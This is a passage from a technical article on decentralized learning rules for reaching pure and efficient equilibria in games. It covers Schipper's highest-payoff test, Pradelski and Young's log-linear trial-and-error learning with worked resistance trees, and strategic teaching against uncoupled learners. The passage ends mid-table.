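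The proof uses Hart and Mas-Colell's four regions, but replaces "equilibrium" with "best profile", meaning a profile that gives every player their highest payoff. As before, a repeated best profile is absorbing, and every player draws an action at random whenever the last two profiles differ.

Only the last region, where some other profile has just repeated, changes. In a common-interest game, the players either all pass the modified test or all fail it, so everyone there draws at once and nobody has to break the repetition first. From any state, the players therefore lock into a best profile within two periods with probability at least 1/M², which means they eventually do so with probability one.

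### What the better equilibrium costs

The previous section's formula for the expected wait is exact here because every player draws until the search ends, but e counts only the best profiles. The running example has M = 4 and one best profile, so the average wait is 4 × 5 / 1 = 20 periods. The two-period procedure takes 10 on average because it can also stop at AA.

Players search longer under the modified rule, and they average 32.5 per period while searching. Afterwards they get 50 each, compared with an average of 45 under the original rule. Counting payoffs from the first period, the modified rule gives a higher expected total if the game lasts at least 35 periods.

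Players can avoid most of this wait if the rule no longer requires a profile to repeat. Each player then repeats their action if the last profile gave them their highest payoff, and otherwise draws an action uniformly at random. Since the players always pass or fail this test together, they stop changing actions the first time they reach a best profile. In the running example, this takes four periods on average. In general, the average falls from roughly M² divided by the number of best profiles to M divided by that number.

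| Rule | Average wait, running example | Chance of ending at BB | Average wait, ten hunters who must all choose stag | Chance of ending at all-stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-reply test after a repetition | 10 | 50% | about half a million | about 48% |
| Highest-payoff test after a repetition | 20 | 100% | 1,049,600 | 100% |
| Highest-payoff test every period | 4 | 100% | 1,024 | 100% |

At one period per second, ten hunters would wait about 17 minutes under the last rule and 12 days under Schipper's.

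### Whether the players still need a repetition

The simpler rule uses only one period of recall. This is consistent with Hart and Mas-Colell's Theorem 1, because the theorem concerns rules that must work in every game with a pure equilibrium. The three-player game that helps prove the theorem is a common-interest game, since everyone gets 6 at (γ, γ, γ) and nobody gets more than 4 elsewhere. If the players tested for the highest payoff in every period, they would find the equilibrium after 27 periods on average.

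The theorem requires player 2 to stay at (α, β, α) because that profile could be the only equilibrium in another game where player 2's payoffs are the same. But that other game can't be a common-interest game, because a common-interest game always has an equilibrium that gives player 2 their highest payoff, and player 2 gets only 4 at (α, β, α).

A repetition is still useful in the theorem's 3×3 game. Both players get 1 at (γ, γ), but exactly one of them gets 1 at every other profile, so the game does not have common interests. If they test in every period, they can never reach (γ, γ) from another profile, as in the theorem. Under Schipper's rule they can, because both draw once the dissatisfied player breaks a repetition. For the same reason, Schipper's rule works in every game with a profile that gives all players their highest payoff, even if some of them also get it at other profiles.

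In many common-interest games, though, players who know their own payoff functions do not need to search. In the running example, each player can see that BB is the best profile and could play B from the first period. The search matters when several profiles are equally good. Suppose two friends choose among ten cafés and each get 50 if they meet and 0 otherwise. They know they want to meet, but not where. If they test in every period, they meet after 10 periods on average and then keep going to the same café. If they require a repetition, the average is 1,010. Schipper acknowledges that such coordination problems can arise but still describes common-interest games as "strategically trivial" in one sense, because players can deduce an equilibrium action from their own payoffs.

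The search also works for players who know very little about the game. To test in every period, a player needs to know only their last action, the payoff it brought and the highest payoff they could receive. They do not have to observe other players' actions or know what payoffs untried actions would bring. The rule is therefore completely uncoupled, except that each player must know their highest possible payoff.

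### Why the test does not work in every game

Suppose again that the column player gets 60 at BA in the running example, which leaves AA as the only equilibrium. The row player's highest payoff is at BB and the column player's is at BA. No profile gives both players their highest payoff, so under Schipper's rule they never settle. In the long run they play AA in about 25% of periods, roughly as often as if they always chose at random.

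Either payoff function could belong to a common-interest game, given suitable payoffs for the other player. Players can tell from their own payoffs which profile they like best, but they need to know that the game has common interests to know that the others agree. They therefore have some information about the other players' payoffs, even though the rule is uncoupled.

Changing the test cannot solve the problem for all games. The following argument directly extends the switching argument behind Theorem 1, but it does not appear in Schipper's paper or Hart and Mas-Colell's.

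Suppose an uncoupled, stationary rule with R-recall guarantees almost sure convergence to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. Let a be a *strict* equilibrium, meaning that any player who deviated alone would get a lower payoff. AA in the original example is strict.

1. Choose a player i and keep their payoffs. Change everyone else's payoffs so that their action in a is better than any alternative, whatever the others do.
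2. In the changed game, a is the only equilibrium, because the others always prefer their actions in a, and aᵢ is player i's only best reply to them. Play must therefore reach a and stay there.
3. Once a has occurred R times in a row, player i must repeat aᵢ with certainty, for the same reason as in Theorem 1.
4. Player i has the same payoffs in the original game, so they must also repeat aᵢ there after the same history.
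5. The same holds for every other player, so a is absorbing in the original game after R repetitions, even if another equilibrium is better for everyone.

In the running example, raising the column player's payoff at BA to 60 shows that the row player must stay at AA. Raising the row player's payoff at AB to 60 shows the same for the column player. With the original payoffs, both players must therefore stay at AA after R repetitions, even though each would get 10 more at BB.

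So no such rule can guarantee an efficient equilibrium from every starting history. The argument does not show how often the players reach a history in which a bad equilibrium has already occurred R times. If they draw uniformly in the first R periods, they start with R repetitions of AA with probability 1/4ᴿ, or 1/16 for R = 2. But stationarity does not restrict the first R periods, so a rule might avoid such histories, for example by having the players use those periods to signal how they rank the profiles.

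The argument also requires a strict equilibrium. If player i had another best reply, the changed game would have a second equilibrium, and play could settle there instead.

### A narrower class or weaker convergence

One way around this result is to require convergence only in common-interest games, as Schipper does. The second step of the argument then fails. A changed game in which AA is the only equilibrium cannot have common interests, since the row player's highest payoff is not at AA. The rule does not have to converge in that game, so the row player is free to leave AA.

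The other way is to accept a weaker kind of convergence, such as playing an efficient equilibrium most of the time. Players may then keep a small probability of leaving any equilibrium, and the third step of the argument no longer applies.

Players who do not know their highest payoff may converge only in a weaker sense, even when they have common interests. A player who has never received more than 40 cannot tell whether a payoff of 50 is possible. Researchers often give such players an *aspiration level*, a payoff below which they are dissatisfied and more likely to change their action. In the running example with a test in every period, any fixed level above 40 and up to 50 leads both players to BB. With a level of 35, they stop at whichever of AA and BB they reach first, and with 55 they never stop.

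Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2022), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, found a similar contrast in a harder setting. The game depends on a changing state that all players see, but they do not see one another's actions. An earlier algorithm by Arslan and Yüksel guaranteed an equilibrium, but it could be far from the best one. The new algorithm converges almost surely to the best joint behaviour if players have fixed aspiration levels that separate it from all others. If players instead estimate from their recent results what they can achieve, the guarantee is only probabilistic.

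Players with high aspirations can also reach the efficient outcome when they revise those aspirations with experience. *Satisficing Leads to Cooperation in Mutual Interests Games* (Pazgal, 1998) showed that players who start with high enough aspirations and make occasional random errors reach the best outcome with probability close to one. *Satisficing and optimality in 2×2 common interest games* (Kim, 1999) proved that, in symmetric common-interest games with two players and two actions each, the efficient outcome is the only long-run state if aspirations start near the efficient payoff and adjust slowly enough. In coordination games, play takes longer to settle on that outcome when risk dominance favours the other equilibrium more strongly. Risk dominance does not affect how long this takes under Schipper's rule, because players reject anything below their highest payoff without comparing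 AA with BB.

In the model of Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), each of two players switches actions only when their payoff falls below their aspiration, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. Aspirations follow past payoffs and occasionally change at random. If aspirations adjust slowly and the random changes are rare, both players eventually cooperate most of the time, even in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

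## Reaching efficient equilibria in general games through rare experiments

Players who lock into every pure equilibrium they repeat will sometimes lock into a bad one. Pradelski and Young therefore give up lock-in. Under their rule, *log-linear trial and error learning*, players never stop experimenting, but they experiment so rarely that they spend most periods at a welfare-maximizing equilibrium, the pure equilibrium with the highest sum of payoffs. This equilibrium is efficient, because any equilibrium that was better for someone and worse for nobody would have a higher sum.

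The rule works in every generic game that has a pure equilibrium, whether or not the players have common interests. It is completely uncoupled, so the players don't need to know they are in a game.

### Why the experiments have to continue

Even at an equilibrium, players who see only their own payoffs must try other actions to learn what payoffs those actions give. One trial is not conclusive, since another player may have been experimenting in the same period. A player who stops experimenting for good might be in a game where another action is a better reply.

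Babichenko proved that no completely uncoupled rule with finite memory can ensure that, in almost all games with a pure equilibrium, the share of periods spent at such an equilibrium converges to 1 almost surely. This result is stronger than one that only rules out convergence of play, because the share could converge to 1 even if the players kept leaving equilibrium, at ever longer intervals.

Pradelski and Young set a slightly weaker goal. Players can spend any share of periods below 100% in an efficient equilibrium if they set their rate of experiments, ε, low enough. They cannot reach 100% because experiments interrupt the equilibrium. If two players each experiment in 1% of periods, they play BB only about 98% of the time, even when it is their usual profile.

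The experiments also give the players a way out of inefficient equilibria such as AA.

### Trial and error without ranking the equilibria

*Learning by Trial and Error* (Young, 2008) introduced the design. Under an earlier, simpler rule, each player occasionally tries another action and adopts it if the payoff rises. This is enough in weakly acyclic games, where some sequence of one-player best replies leads from every profile to a pure equilibrium. In other games, players who improve one at a time can cycle through the same profiles without reaching an equilibrium.

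Young adds a rule for players whose payoff falls through no action of their own. If the payoff stays down for a second period, the player becomes discontent and starts choosing actions at random. This can lower other players' payoffs and make them discontent too.

In the three-action game where Top-Left pays both players 9, one-player improvements from Middle-Centre cycle through four cells. Suppose the column player tries Right and adopts it because their payoff rises from 1 to 2. The row player's payoff falls from 2 to 1, and after two periods at 1 the row player starts to search. If the row player then plays Top twice, the column player gets 0 both times and starts searching too. Both now draw at random, and each joint draw gives Top-Left with probability 1/9. Each player here starts searching because their own payoff has fallen. The two-period procedure also gets everyone to search at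 once, but it relies on players seeing that a profile has changed.

Young proved that the players spend as large a share of periods as desired at pure equilibria if ε is small enough. This is because equilibria are harder to leave. Away from equilibrium, some player can gain by switching, so one experiment is enough to change what the players usually do. At an equilibrium, no single experiment succeeds, so only two or more experiments, together or in close succession, can cause more than a brief interruption.

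This argument applies equally to all pure equilibria. In the running example, leaving either AA or BB takes two experiments, and once all players are discontent, they can settle at either one without another experiment. The shares of time at AA and BB therefore depend on how readily discontent players settle down, which Young leaves almost entirely open. In simulations of another game with two pure equilibria, changing only the formula for settling down moved one equilibrium's share of time from about 72% to about 13%.

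### Moods, benchmarks and acceptance

Pradelski and Young keep this structure and change how players accept what they find. Each player remembers three things:

- a *benchmark action*, which they play when they are not searching
- a *benchmark payoff*, which they expect it to bring
- a *mood*, which determines how they search

There are four moods:

| Mood | What the player does | How the mood changes |
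|---|---|---|
| **Content** | plays the benchmark action, but with probability ε tries a different one | if the payoff changes without an experiment, becomes hopeful after a rise and watchful after a fall |
| **Hopeful** | plays the benchmark action | content with a higher benchmark payoff if the payoff is still up; content as before if it is back to normal; watchful if it is now below normal |
| **Watchful** | plays the benchmark action | discontent if the payoff is still down; content if it is back to normal; hopeful if it is now above normal |
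| **Discontent** | draws uniformly from all actions in every period | becomes content on accepting the latest action and payoff as new benchmarks |

Pradelski and Young compare a content player to a commuter who usually drives the same way to work and occasionally tries another route. If the usual route gets slower for several days in a row, the commuter starts trying routes every day and eventually settles for one that seems good enough.

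A content player whose experiment raises their payoff by Δ adopts the new action with probability ε^G(Δ), and otherwise returns to the old one. They never adopt an action that brought no gain. A discontent player who has just received a payoff of u accepts it with probability ε^F(u). F and G are decreasing, so larger gains and higher payoffs are more likely to be accepted. In the basic version F and G are linear, so the logarithm of each probability is linear in payoffs, which gives the rule its name.

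For the running example, Pradelski and Young use

F(u) = 0.1 − 0.001u and G(Δ) = 0.5 − 0.01Δ.

With ε = 0.01, a discontent player accepts a payoff of 50 with probability 0.01^0.05, or about 79%, and a payoff of 10 with probability 66%. A content player adopts an experiment that gained 30 with probability 40%, and one that gained 20 with probability 25%.

Content players look at the *change* in their payoff, whereas discontent players look at its *level*. Pradelski and Young explain that someone who has tried many actions in a row no longer cares much about what they used to earn. Using the level also matters for the theorem, because it makes it easier for players to settle on profiles with high payoffs.

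### What the players select

The theorem requires the game to be *interdependent*: at any action profile, any group that does not include every player can change the payoff of at least one player outside it by changing its own actions. All games without payoff ties have this property, and so do many with ties. In a traffic game, for example, a driver who changes route usually doesn't affect drivers on distant roads, but could affect them by switching to those roads.

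Without interdependence, discontent might not spread. Young gives a three-player example in which player 3 always receives the same payoff. If player 3 starts out content, their experiments never bring a gain and the others' actions never cause them a loss, so player 3 never changes their benchmark action. The other two may then be stuck in a game that has no pure equilibrium but would have one if player 3 switched. The two-period procedure avoids this problem because everyone draws again after any change of profile, whatever their payoffs.

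Theorem 1 of Pradelski and Young describes the stochastically stable states, those in which the process still spends a positive share of its time as ε goes to zero. The theorem applies to every interdependent game if G always lies between 0 and 1/2 and F between 0 and 1/(2n), where n is the number of players.

- If the game has a pure equilibrium, then in every stochastically stable state all players are content and their benchmark actions form a welfare-maximizing pure equilibrium.
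- If the game has none, the stochastically stable states maximize fW − gS. Here W is the sum of payoffs, S is the largest gain that any player could make by switching alone, and f and g are the slopes of F and G without their minus signs.

The second part covers games in which the two-period procedure would search for ever. In the paper's example, the four profiles pay (30, 30) at AA, (0, 40) at AB, (24, 23) at BA and (10, 20) at BB, and at each of them somebody wants to move:

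| Profile | Sum of payoffs, W | Largest gain from switching, S | Selected when g/f is |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 60 | 10 | below 3.25 |
| AB | 40 | 10 | never |
| BA | 47 | 6 | between 3.25 and about 5.67 |
| BB | 30 | 3 | above about 5.67 |

If players respond strongly to the size of a gain, they quickly abandon a profile that offers a large one. They then spend most of their time at BB, where the available gain is smallest, even though BB has the lowest total payoff.

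### Resistances and trees

To prove the theorem, Pradelski and Young compare how unlikely moves between states are when ε is very small. If the probability of a move is roughly proportional to ε^r, then r is the *resistance* of the move. Each experiment adds 1 to the resistance, and each acceptance adds the value of F or G. Draws by discontent players add nothing, because their probabilities do not shrink with ε.

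In the running example, only five states matter in the long run: the four in which both players are content with one of the profiles, and a state D in which both are discontent.

Suppose the players are content at AB, where the row player gets 30 and the column player gets 10. The column player experiments with A, which takes them to AA and raises the column player's payoff by 30. The experiment has resistance 1 and adopting A has resistance G(30) = 0.2, so moving from AB to AA has resistance 1.2. The row player now gets 40, turns hopeful, and a period later is content with 40. Moving from AB to BB requires an experiment by the row player, who gains only 20, so the resistance is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3.

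Leaving BB is harder. If the row player tries A, their payoff drops to 30 and they go back to B. The column player, who got 10 instead of 50, becomes watchful but is content again after the next period. If the row player experiments again in that period, however, the column player gets 10 twice and becomes discontent. The column player's random choices can then make the row player discontent too without any more experiments, so the move from BB to D has resistance 2. The move from AA to D also has resistance 2.

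From D, both players must accept what they get. This has resistance 2F(50) = 0.10 at BB, 2F(40) = 0.12 at AA, and F(30) + F(10) = 0.16 at AB and BA.

BB is the easiest state to enter and, with AA, the hardest to leave, but a proof has to account for all routes, including those that pass through other states. It does so with *rooted trees*. A rooted tree has one state as its root and one arrow out of every other state, so that following the arrows always leads to the root. The tree's total resistance is the sum of the resistances of its arrows.

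A state's long-run share of the time is proportional to a sum over all the trees rooted there, in which each tree contributes the product of its arrows' probabilities. That product is roughly ε raised to the tree's total resistance. As ε goes to zero, the tree with the lowest total outweighs all others, and its root is the stochastically stable state. These are the lowest totals for each root:

| Root | Arrows and their resistances | Total |
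|---|---|---|
| **BB** | AB → AA 1.20, BA → AA 1.20, AA → D 2, D → BB 0.10 | 4.50 |
| **AA** | AB → AA 1.20, BA → AA 1.20, BB → D 2, D → AA 0.12 | 4.52 |
| **AB** | BA → AA 1.20, AA → D 2, BB → D 2, D → AB 0.16 | 5.36 |
| **D** | AB → AA 1.20, BA → AA 1.20, AA → D 2, BB → D 2 | 6.40 |

BA has the same total as AB. BB has the lowest total, so it is the only stochastically stable profile, even though AA is risk-dominant. Many other learning models with rare mistakes select the risk-dominant equilibrium in such games.

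The table also shows how the theorem works in general. Every equilibrium has resistance 2 to leave, so they differ only in how hard they are to enter from D. Entry has resistance F(u₁) + … + F(uₙ), which is lowest where the sum of payoffs is highest. A non-equilibrium profile with very high payoffs might be even easier to enter, but the bounds on F and G ensure that its easier exit outweighs this. Since F is below 1/(2n), easier entry lowers the resistance by less than 1/2. Since G is below 1/2, leaving a non-equilibrium has resistance below 1.5, which is more than 1/2 lower than for an equilibrium.

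### How rare the experiments must be

BB's total is only 0.02 lower than AA's. As ε goes to zero, the ratio of time at AA to time at BB therefore shrinks like ε^0.02, which falls to 1/10 only when ε is 10⁻⁵⁰. This estimate and the figures below follow from the rule and acceptance functions in Pradelski and Young's paper, but do not appear in it.

For larger values of ε, routes with slightly higher resistance matter too, and some of them favour AA. Players who leave D may settle at AB, for instance, and from there they are more likely to go on to AA than to BB. A discontent player may also accept 30 for action A while the other is still searching, and then find that the payoff rises to 40. Following all the moods through the search gives these approximate shares:

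| Rate of experiments, ε | BB's share of the time spent at AA or BB | Average wait at BB before two experiments make someone discontent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about half | 5,000 periods |
| 1 in a million | 41% | 5 × 10¹¹ periods |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 53% | 5 × 10³⁹ periods |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ | 87% | 5 × 10⁹⁹ periods |

With one experiment in a million periods, the players spend more time at the worse equilibrium. When experiments are rare enough that they spend most of their time at BB, leaving either equilibrium takes longer than any real game could last. The theorem is correct about the limit, but in this example we can learn little from the limit about play at practical rates of experiment.

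Steeper acceptance functions would help. For two players, F must stay between 0 and 1/4, so over payoffs from 10 to 50 it can fall by at most 0.00625 per unit. The difference between the totals for AA and BB can then approach 0.125, but ε^0.125 falls to 1/10 only at ε = 10⁻⁸. When F is linear, the difference is less than half of the average gain per player from the better equilibrium, measured as a fraction of the range of payoffs, so two nearly equally good equilibria are hard to separate in any game.

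Pradelski and Young acknowledge that taking ε to zero makes the expected wait very long. They suggest that moderate rates might quickly lead close to equilibrium in some classes of games, but leave this as an open problem. In support, they cite Young's 1998 finding that when large populations play two-player, two-action games, learning can strongly favour the stochastically stable states even if experiments are frequent. They intend the rule for engineering, where a designer can build it into the components of a system, and do not propose it as a description of human behaviour.

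### Why the units of payoff matter

Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by three doesn't affect the two-period procedure, because no best reply changes. The same rescaling can change the outcome of log-linear trial and error learning, which adds up payoffs across players and so implicitly compares one player's units with another's.

Suppose that the column player in the running example gets 70 at AA instead of 40. AA and BB are still equilibria, and both are now efficient, since the row player prefers BB and the column player prefers AA. The sums are 110 at AA and 100 at BB, so the players select AA. If the row player's payoffs are then tripled, the sums become 190 and 200, and the players select BB. (F and G must fit the wider range of payoffs.) The row player's preferences are the same as before, but their preference for BB now affects the search more, because the gaps between their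 payoffs are larger and have more influence on what they accept.

This is a drawback if the payoffs measure people's satisfaction, which may have no common unit, but it is useful to a designer. Pradelski and Young's Theorem 2 lets each player i have their own acceptance function Fᵢ, which need not be linear. The players then select an equilibrium that minimizes F₁(u₁) + … + Fₙ(uₙ). This equilibrium is still efficient because each Fᵢ falls as player i's payoff rises. The designer can therefore give some players more weight than others without losing efficiency. The players can also experiment at different rates without affecting the selection, as long as the ratios between the rates stay fixed as the rates go to zero.

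### Maximizing welfare outside equilibrium

A designer may not care whether the outcome is an equilibrium. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) considers a wind farm in which each turbine slows the wind for those behind it. The aim is to maximize total power, but engineers do not understand the airflow well enough to calculate the best settings, and the turbines cannot observe one another's settings. If each turbine's payoff is its own power output, the best profile maximizes the sum of payoffs. That profile may well not be an equilibrium, because a turbine could produce more by changing its setting to take wind from its neighbours.

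Their rule is completely uncoupled, and each player has only two possible moods. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and c is a constant larger than the number of players.

- A *content* player repeats their benchmark action, except that with probability ε^c they try a different one. If neither their action nor their payoff has changed, they stay content.
- A *discontent* player draws an action uniformly at random.
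- After any change, and in every period of discontent, the player takes the latest action and payoff u as benchmarks. They are then content with probability ε^(1−u) and discontent otherwise.

Under this rule, the chance that a player keeps a new action depends only on the level of the payoff, not on whether the payoff improved. When ε is small, almost any change leaves the player discontent, so one experiment can set off a search by everyone, whether or not the players were at an equilibrium. Leaving any profile has resistance c, so equilibria are no harder to leave than other profiles. Profiles differ only in how easily the players settle on them. The resistance of settling on a profile is the sum of 1 − u over all players, which is lowest where welfare is highest. Hence in every interdependent game, the stochastically stable states are exactly those in which everyone is content with a welfare-maximizing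 profile.

Marden and colleagues work this out for a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1/2 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2/3 and the other gets 0. With c = 2, the lowest total resistances are:

| Root | Total resistance |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 7 |
| Both defect | 7⅓ |
| Only one player defects | 7⅓ |
| Both discontent | 8 |

The players therefore cooperate most of the time when ε is small. Under Pradelski and Young's rule they would mostly defect, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The stability of that equilibrium is useful if the players are free to change their behaviour.

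The selection is also sharper here than in the running example. The difference between the lowest totals is 1/3, and ε^(1/3) falls to 1/10 at ε = 0.001. A content player experiments with probability ε², so at this ε it experiments about once in a million periods, which is still rare but far more frequent than a rate of 10⁻⁵⁰.

Interdependence matters for this rule as well. Suppose the row player gets 1/2 from A and 1/4 from B, whatever the column player does. The column player gets 1/4 at AA, 3/4 at BB and 0 otherwise. BB has the highest sum, 1, compared with 3/4 at AA, but AA is stochastically stable. The column player cannot affect the row player's payoff, so a discontent column player cannot make the row player search again, and the row player tends to settle on A.

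### Letting players signal

Both rules rely on rare experiments partly because the players have no other way to find out how the others are doing. *Achieving Pareto Optimality In Games Via Single-bit Feedback* (2025) lets each player tell the others in every round whether they are satisfied, using one bit. This is enough for the players to converge to the welfare-maximizing profile in any finite game.

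*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) extends the idea to choosing among equilibria in *stochastic games*, where the players' actions affect both their current payoffs and a changing state of the world. A strategy tells a player what to do in each state, and its value is the expected sum of payoffs, with later payoffs counting for less.

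The players try joint strategies uniformly at random. For each one, every player estimates its value to them and checks whether they could do better by changing their own strategy. A player who could gain more than a set tolerance signals "discontent". Otherwise, they signal "content" with a probability that rises with their value U, such as ξ^(C−U), where ξ is between 0 and 1 and C is at least the highest possible value.

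Because the players randomize their signals independently, the probability that all of them signal "content" is the product of these probabilities, and so depends on the sum of the values. In the running example, with payoffs counted in tens, C = 5 and ξ = 1/2, both players always signal "content" at BB. At AA each signals "content" half the time, so both do a quarter of the time. At AB and BA they never both signal "content", because each could gain by switching. Therefore, of the rounds in which both signal "content", 80% are at BB and 20% at AA. The players can count these rounds and then commit to the joint strategy that appears most often.

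This does not require ξ to be close to zero. Players can make an error less likely by counting more rounds, whereas under Pradelski and Young's rule they can improve the odds only by experimenting less. Kiremitci and colleagues can therefore bound the welfare lost during learning. Under mild conditions, the expected total loss, compared with playing the best equilibrium from the start, grows only with the logarithm of time, apart from approximation errors that depend on how the players explore.

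Changing the tolerance can reproduce the aim of either earlier rule. If it is zero, only exact equilibria can receive unanimous approval, and the players look for the best of those. If it is very large, every joint strategy qualifies, and the players maximize welfare without regard to stability. Players may have different tolerances.

In a 2023 variant of regret matching, players exchange information about their payoffs and calculate regret from the group's total payoff instead of their own. They also explore with a small probability that declines over time, and stay with the actions that have produced the highest total so far, whatever their regrets. In coordination games, these changes lead them to the pure equilibrium with the highest welfare. However, the rule is no longer uncoupled, because each player's behaviour now depends on the others' payoffs.

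### Selecting for the worst-off player

Rare experiments can also favour something other than the sum of payoffs. In Wang and Wu (2026), *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, each player holds a belief about how the others behave and plays approximately a best reply to it. After a long block of periods, players may test their beliefs against what they observed. A player whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random. A player whose belief passes usually keeps it, but replaces it with probability ξ^f(V), where V is the value the player expects and f is increasing.

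So players with low values are the most likely to explore. When ξ is tiny, the lowest value of f(V) determines how often the players leave an outcome, because the player with that value is almost always the first to explore. If all players use the same f, the stochastically stable states are approximate equilibria that maximize the payoff of the worst-off player. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) develops the approach for ordinary repeated play of a finite game, and Wang and Wu extend it to games with a changing state and noisy observations.

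This aim and welfare favour different outcomes in the example where AA gives the row player 40 and the column player 70, while BB gives each 50. Pradelski and Young's players select AA, which has the higher sum. Wang and Wu's select BB, or something close to it, because the worst-off player gets 50 there and only 40 at AA. The units matter here too, because a player whose f gives lower numbers explores more readily, which shifts the selection towards outcomes that suit that player.

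An outcome that is good for the players can be bad for everyone else. Wang and Wu apply their result to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce and can base their output on a limited number of past market observations. If the firms are patient, remember enough and observe one another accurately, suitable learning parameters ensure that in every stochastically stable outcome even the least profitable firm earns more than the lowest profit in the one-shot equilibrium. If the firms are identical, their profits can come as close as desired to those of a monopoly. The firms collude without being programmed to maximize joint profits, because a firm with low profits starts to explore, so outcomes that leave any firm with low profits do not last.

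## Whether a player gains by abandoning the procedure

The guarantee for the two-period procedure assumes that everyone follows it. Schipper shows that if one player follows any uncoupled rule that always finds a pure equilibrium, the other player can earn more by using a different rule.

To compare rules, he defines a *learning game*. Two players, Rowena (who chooses rows) and Colin (who chooses columns), each pick one learning rule to use in all two-player games of a given size. Each player's payoff in the learning game is their long-run average payoff in each game, averaged over all those games. A pair of rules is a Nash equilibrium of the learning game if neither player can raise this payoff by changing only their own rule.

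The learning game has equilibria. For example, both players could calculate a Nash equilibrium of each game from the two payoff functions and play it in every period, but that rule is not uncoupled.

### Earning 15 where equilibrium gives 13

Schipper's main example is a simplified market in which two firms choose how much to produce:

| | Colin produces little | Colin produces a medium amount |
|---|---|---|
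| **Rowena produces a medium amount** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| **Rowena produces a lot** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Rowena does better with medium output whatever Colin does, and Colin's best reply is also medium output. In the only equilibrium, therefore, both choose medium output and each receives 13.

Suppose Rowena's payoffs from producing a lot were 17 and 14 instead of 15 and 9, and nothing else changed. She would then prefer to produce a lot whatever Colin did. Colin's best reply to that is to produce little, so the only equilibrium would be for Rowena to produce a lot and Colin to produce little.

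Colin's payoffs are the same in both games, so under an uncoupled rule he responds to any given history in the same way. If Rowena plays the real game as the rule would have her play the altered one, play must settle where it would in the altered game. She then produces a lot, Colin produces little, and she earns 15 instead of 13. Colin's payoff falls from 13 to 7.

If Colin follows the two-period procedure, Rowena can produce a lot in every period. Colin then draws at random until he has produced little twice in a row, which takes six periods on average. From then on he keeps producing little, because that is his best reply to Rowena.

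The argument still holds after small changes to any of the payoffs, so Rowena gains in a whole range of similar games. This range has positive weight in an average over infinitely many games, while a single game would have none. She can therefore raise her overall average by deviating only in these games and following the original rule in all others.

This proves Schipper's Proposition 1, which states that no uncoupled rule both converges to a pure Nash equilibrium in every game that has one and is an equilibrium choice in the learning game. The argument does not depend on how much Colin remembers or how he randomises. The result also holds if convergence is required only in an easier class of games, as long as that class includes the two games above and their neighbours. Those two games are 2×2 games with a single, pure equilibrium. They are also *ordinal potential games*, meaning that some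 function of the action profile rises whenever a player improves their own payoff by changing only their own action. Rowena can gain by misleading Colin even though players who improve one at a time always reach an equilibrium in such games.

Aiming for correlated equilibria does not help either, because each game's only correlated equilibrium is its Nash equilibrium. Rowena could mislead a regret-matching player in the same way.

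The result depends on uncoupledness. If Colin calculated the equilibrium from both payoff functions and ignored Rowena's behaviour, she could not mislead him. Under an uncoupled rule, he can learn about her payoffs only from what she does, and she gains by acting as if her payoffs were different.

### What a teacher can secure

Economists call this kind of manipulation *strategic teaching*. Schipper measures what it can achieve by the *Stackelberg leader payoff*, the most a player could get by committing to an action if the other player then best-replies to it. If there are several best replies, he assumes the other player chooses the one that is worst for the leader. In the market example, Rowena's leader payoff is 15.

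By Proposition 2, a teacher playing against any uncoupled rule that always finds a pure equilibrium can secure at least the leader payoff on average across all two-player games with a pure equilibrium. Her average payoff is strictly higher than it would be if she followed the rule herself.

The proof generalises the example. Rowena behaves as if her payoffs made the action she would choose as leader better than any other, whatever Colin does. When best replies are unique, the only equilibrium of the game with these invented payoffs is that action together with Colin's best reply to it, so play settles there.

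In games with unique best replies, a player's leader payoff is at least what she would get in any pure equilibrium, because she could commit to her equilibrium action. In some games, such as the market example, it is higher.

Teaching does not always hurt the other player. In the running example, where each player gets 40 at AA and 50 at BB, the row player's leader payoff is 50. If the row player always plays B and the column player follows the two-period procedure, they always end at BB, so each expects 50 instead of 45.

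To choose the right action, a teacher, Rowena, may need to know Colin's payoffs, but Schipper shows that she can learn what she needs from his behaviour. If Colin's rule is stationary and has finite recall, she can act for a long time as if she had one set of payoffs, see where he settles, and then try another set. His rule depends only on recent play, so these trials do not make him harder to teach later.

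This is especially easy against the two-period procedure. Rowena can hold each of her actions until Colin settles and compare what she earns. If each player has m actions and Colin has one best reply to each of Rowena's, he takes m(m + 1) periods on average to settle, or 110 periods per trial with ten actions. She does not need to know Colin's payoffs or see his actions, as long as she holds each action long enough.

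The gain from teaching persists even if players value later payoffs slightly less, or aim only to be near an equilibrium most of the time. It also appears in games whose equilibria are mixed. Suppose Rowena wins 2 instead of 1 in matching pennies when both coins show heads. If both players learn the new equilibrium, she gets 0.2 per period on average. If she behaves as if nothing had changed, Colin keeps showing heads half the time, and she gets 0.25.

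The roles can also be reversed. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) show in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that when a leader learns by observing a follower's responses, the follower can work out which payoffs to pretend to have.

Teaching works only if the other player is learning. Suppose the column player in the running example gets 70 at AA, so that the row player prefers BB and the column player prefers AA. If each tries to teach the other, the row player keeps playing B and the column player keeps playing A, and they get 10 and 30. Schipper's result therefore shows that a player has a reason to leave the rule if the other follows it, but not that both would gain if both left.

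The incentive can also be weaker in a large population whose members meet at random, because one player's behaviour then has little effect on how future opponents play. But Schipper points out that a large population does not always remove the incentive. He cites an example by Glenn Ellison in which one player's influence spreads from opponent to opponent, and teaching can become more effective as the population grows.

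### Exceptions, and a gap in them

Some classes of games have uncoupled rules that no player gains by abandoning. Proposition 3 covers one such class, games that players can solve by one round of *dominance*. An action is weakly dominated if some alternative, possibly a mixed one, is never worse and sometimes better. In these games, once both players discard their weakly dominated actions, each is indifferent among those that remain. Each player can therefore choose any remaining action from the start and ignore what the other does, so neither can influence the other's play by deviating.

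The prisoner's dilemma is an example. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, use these payoffs:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
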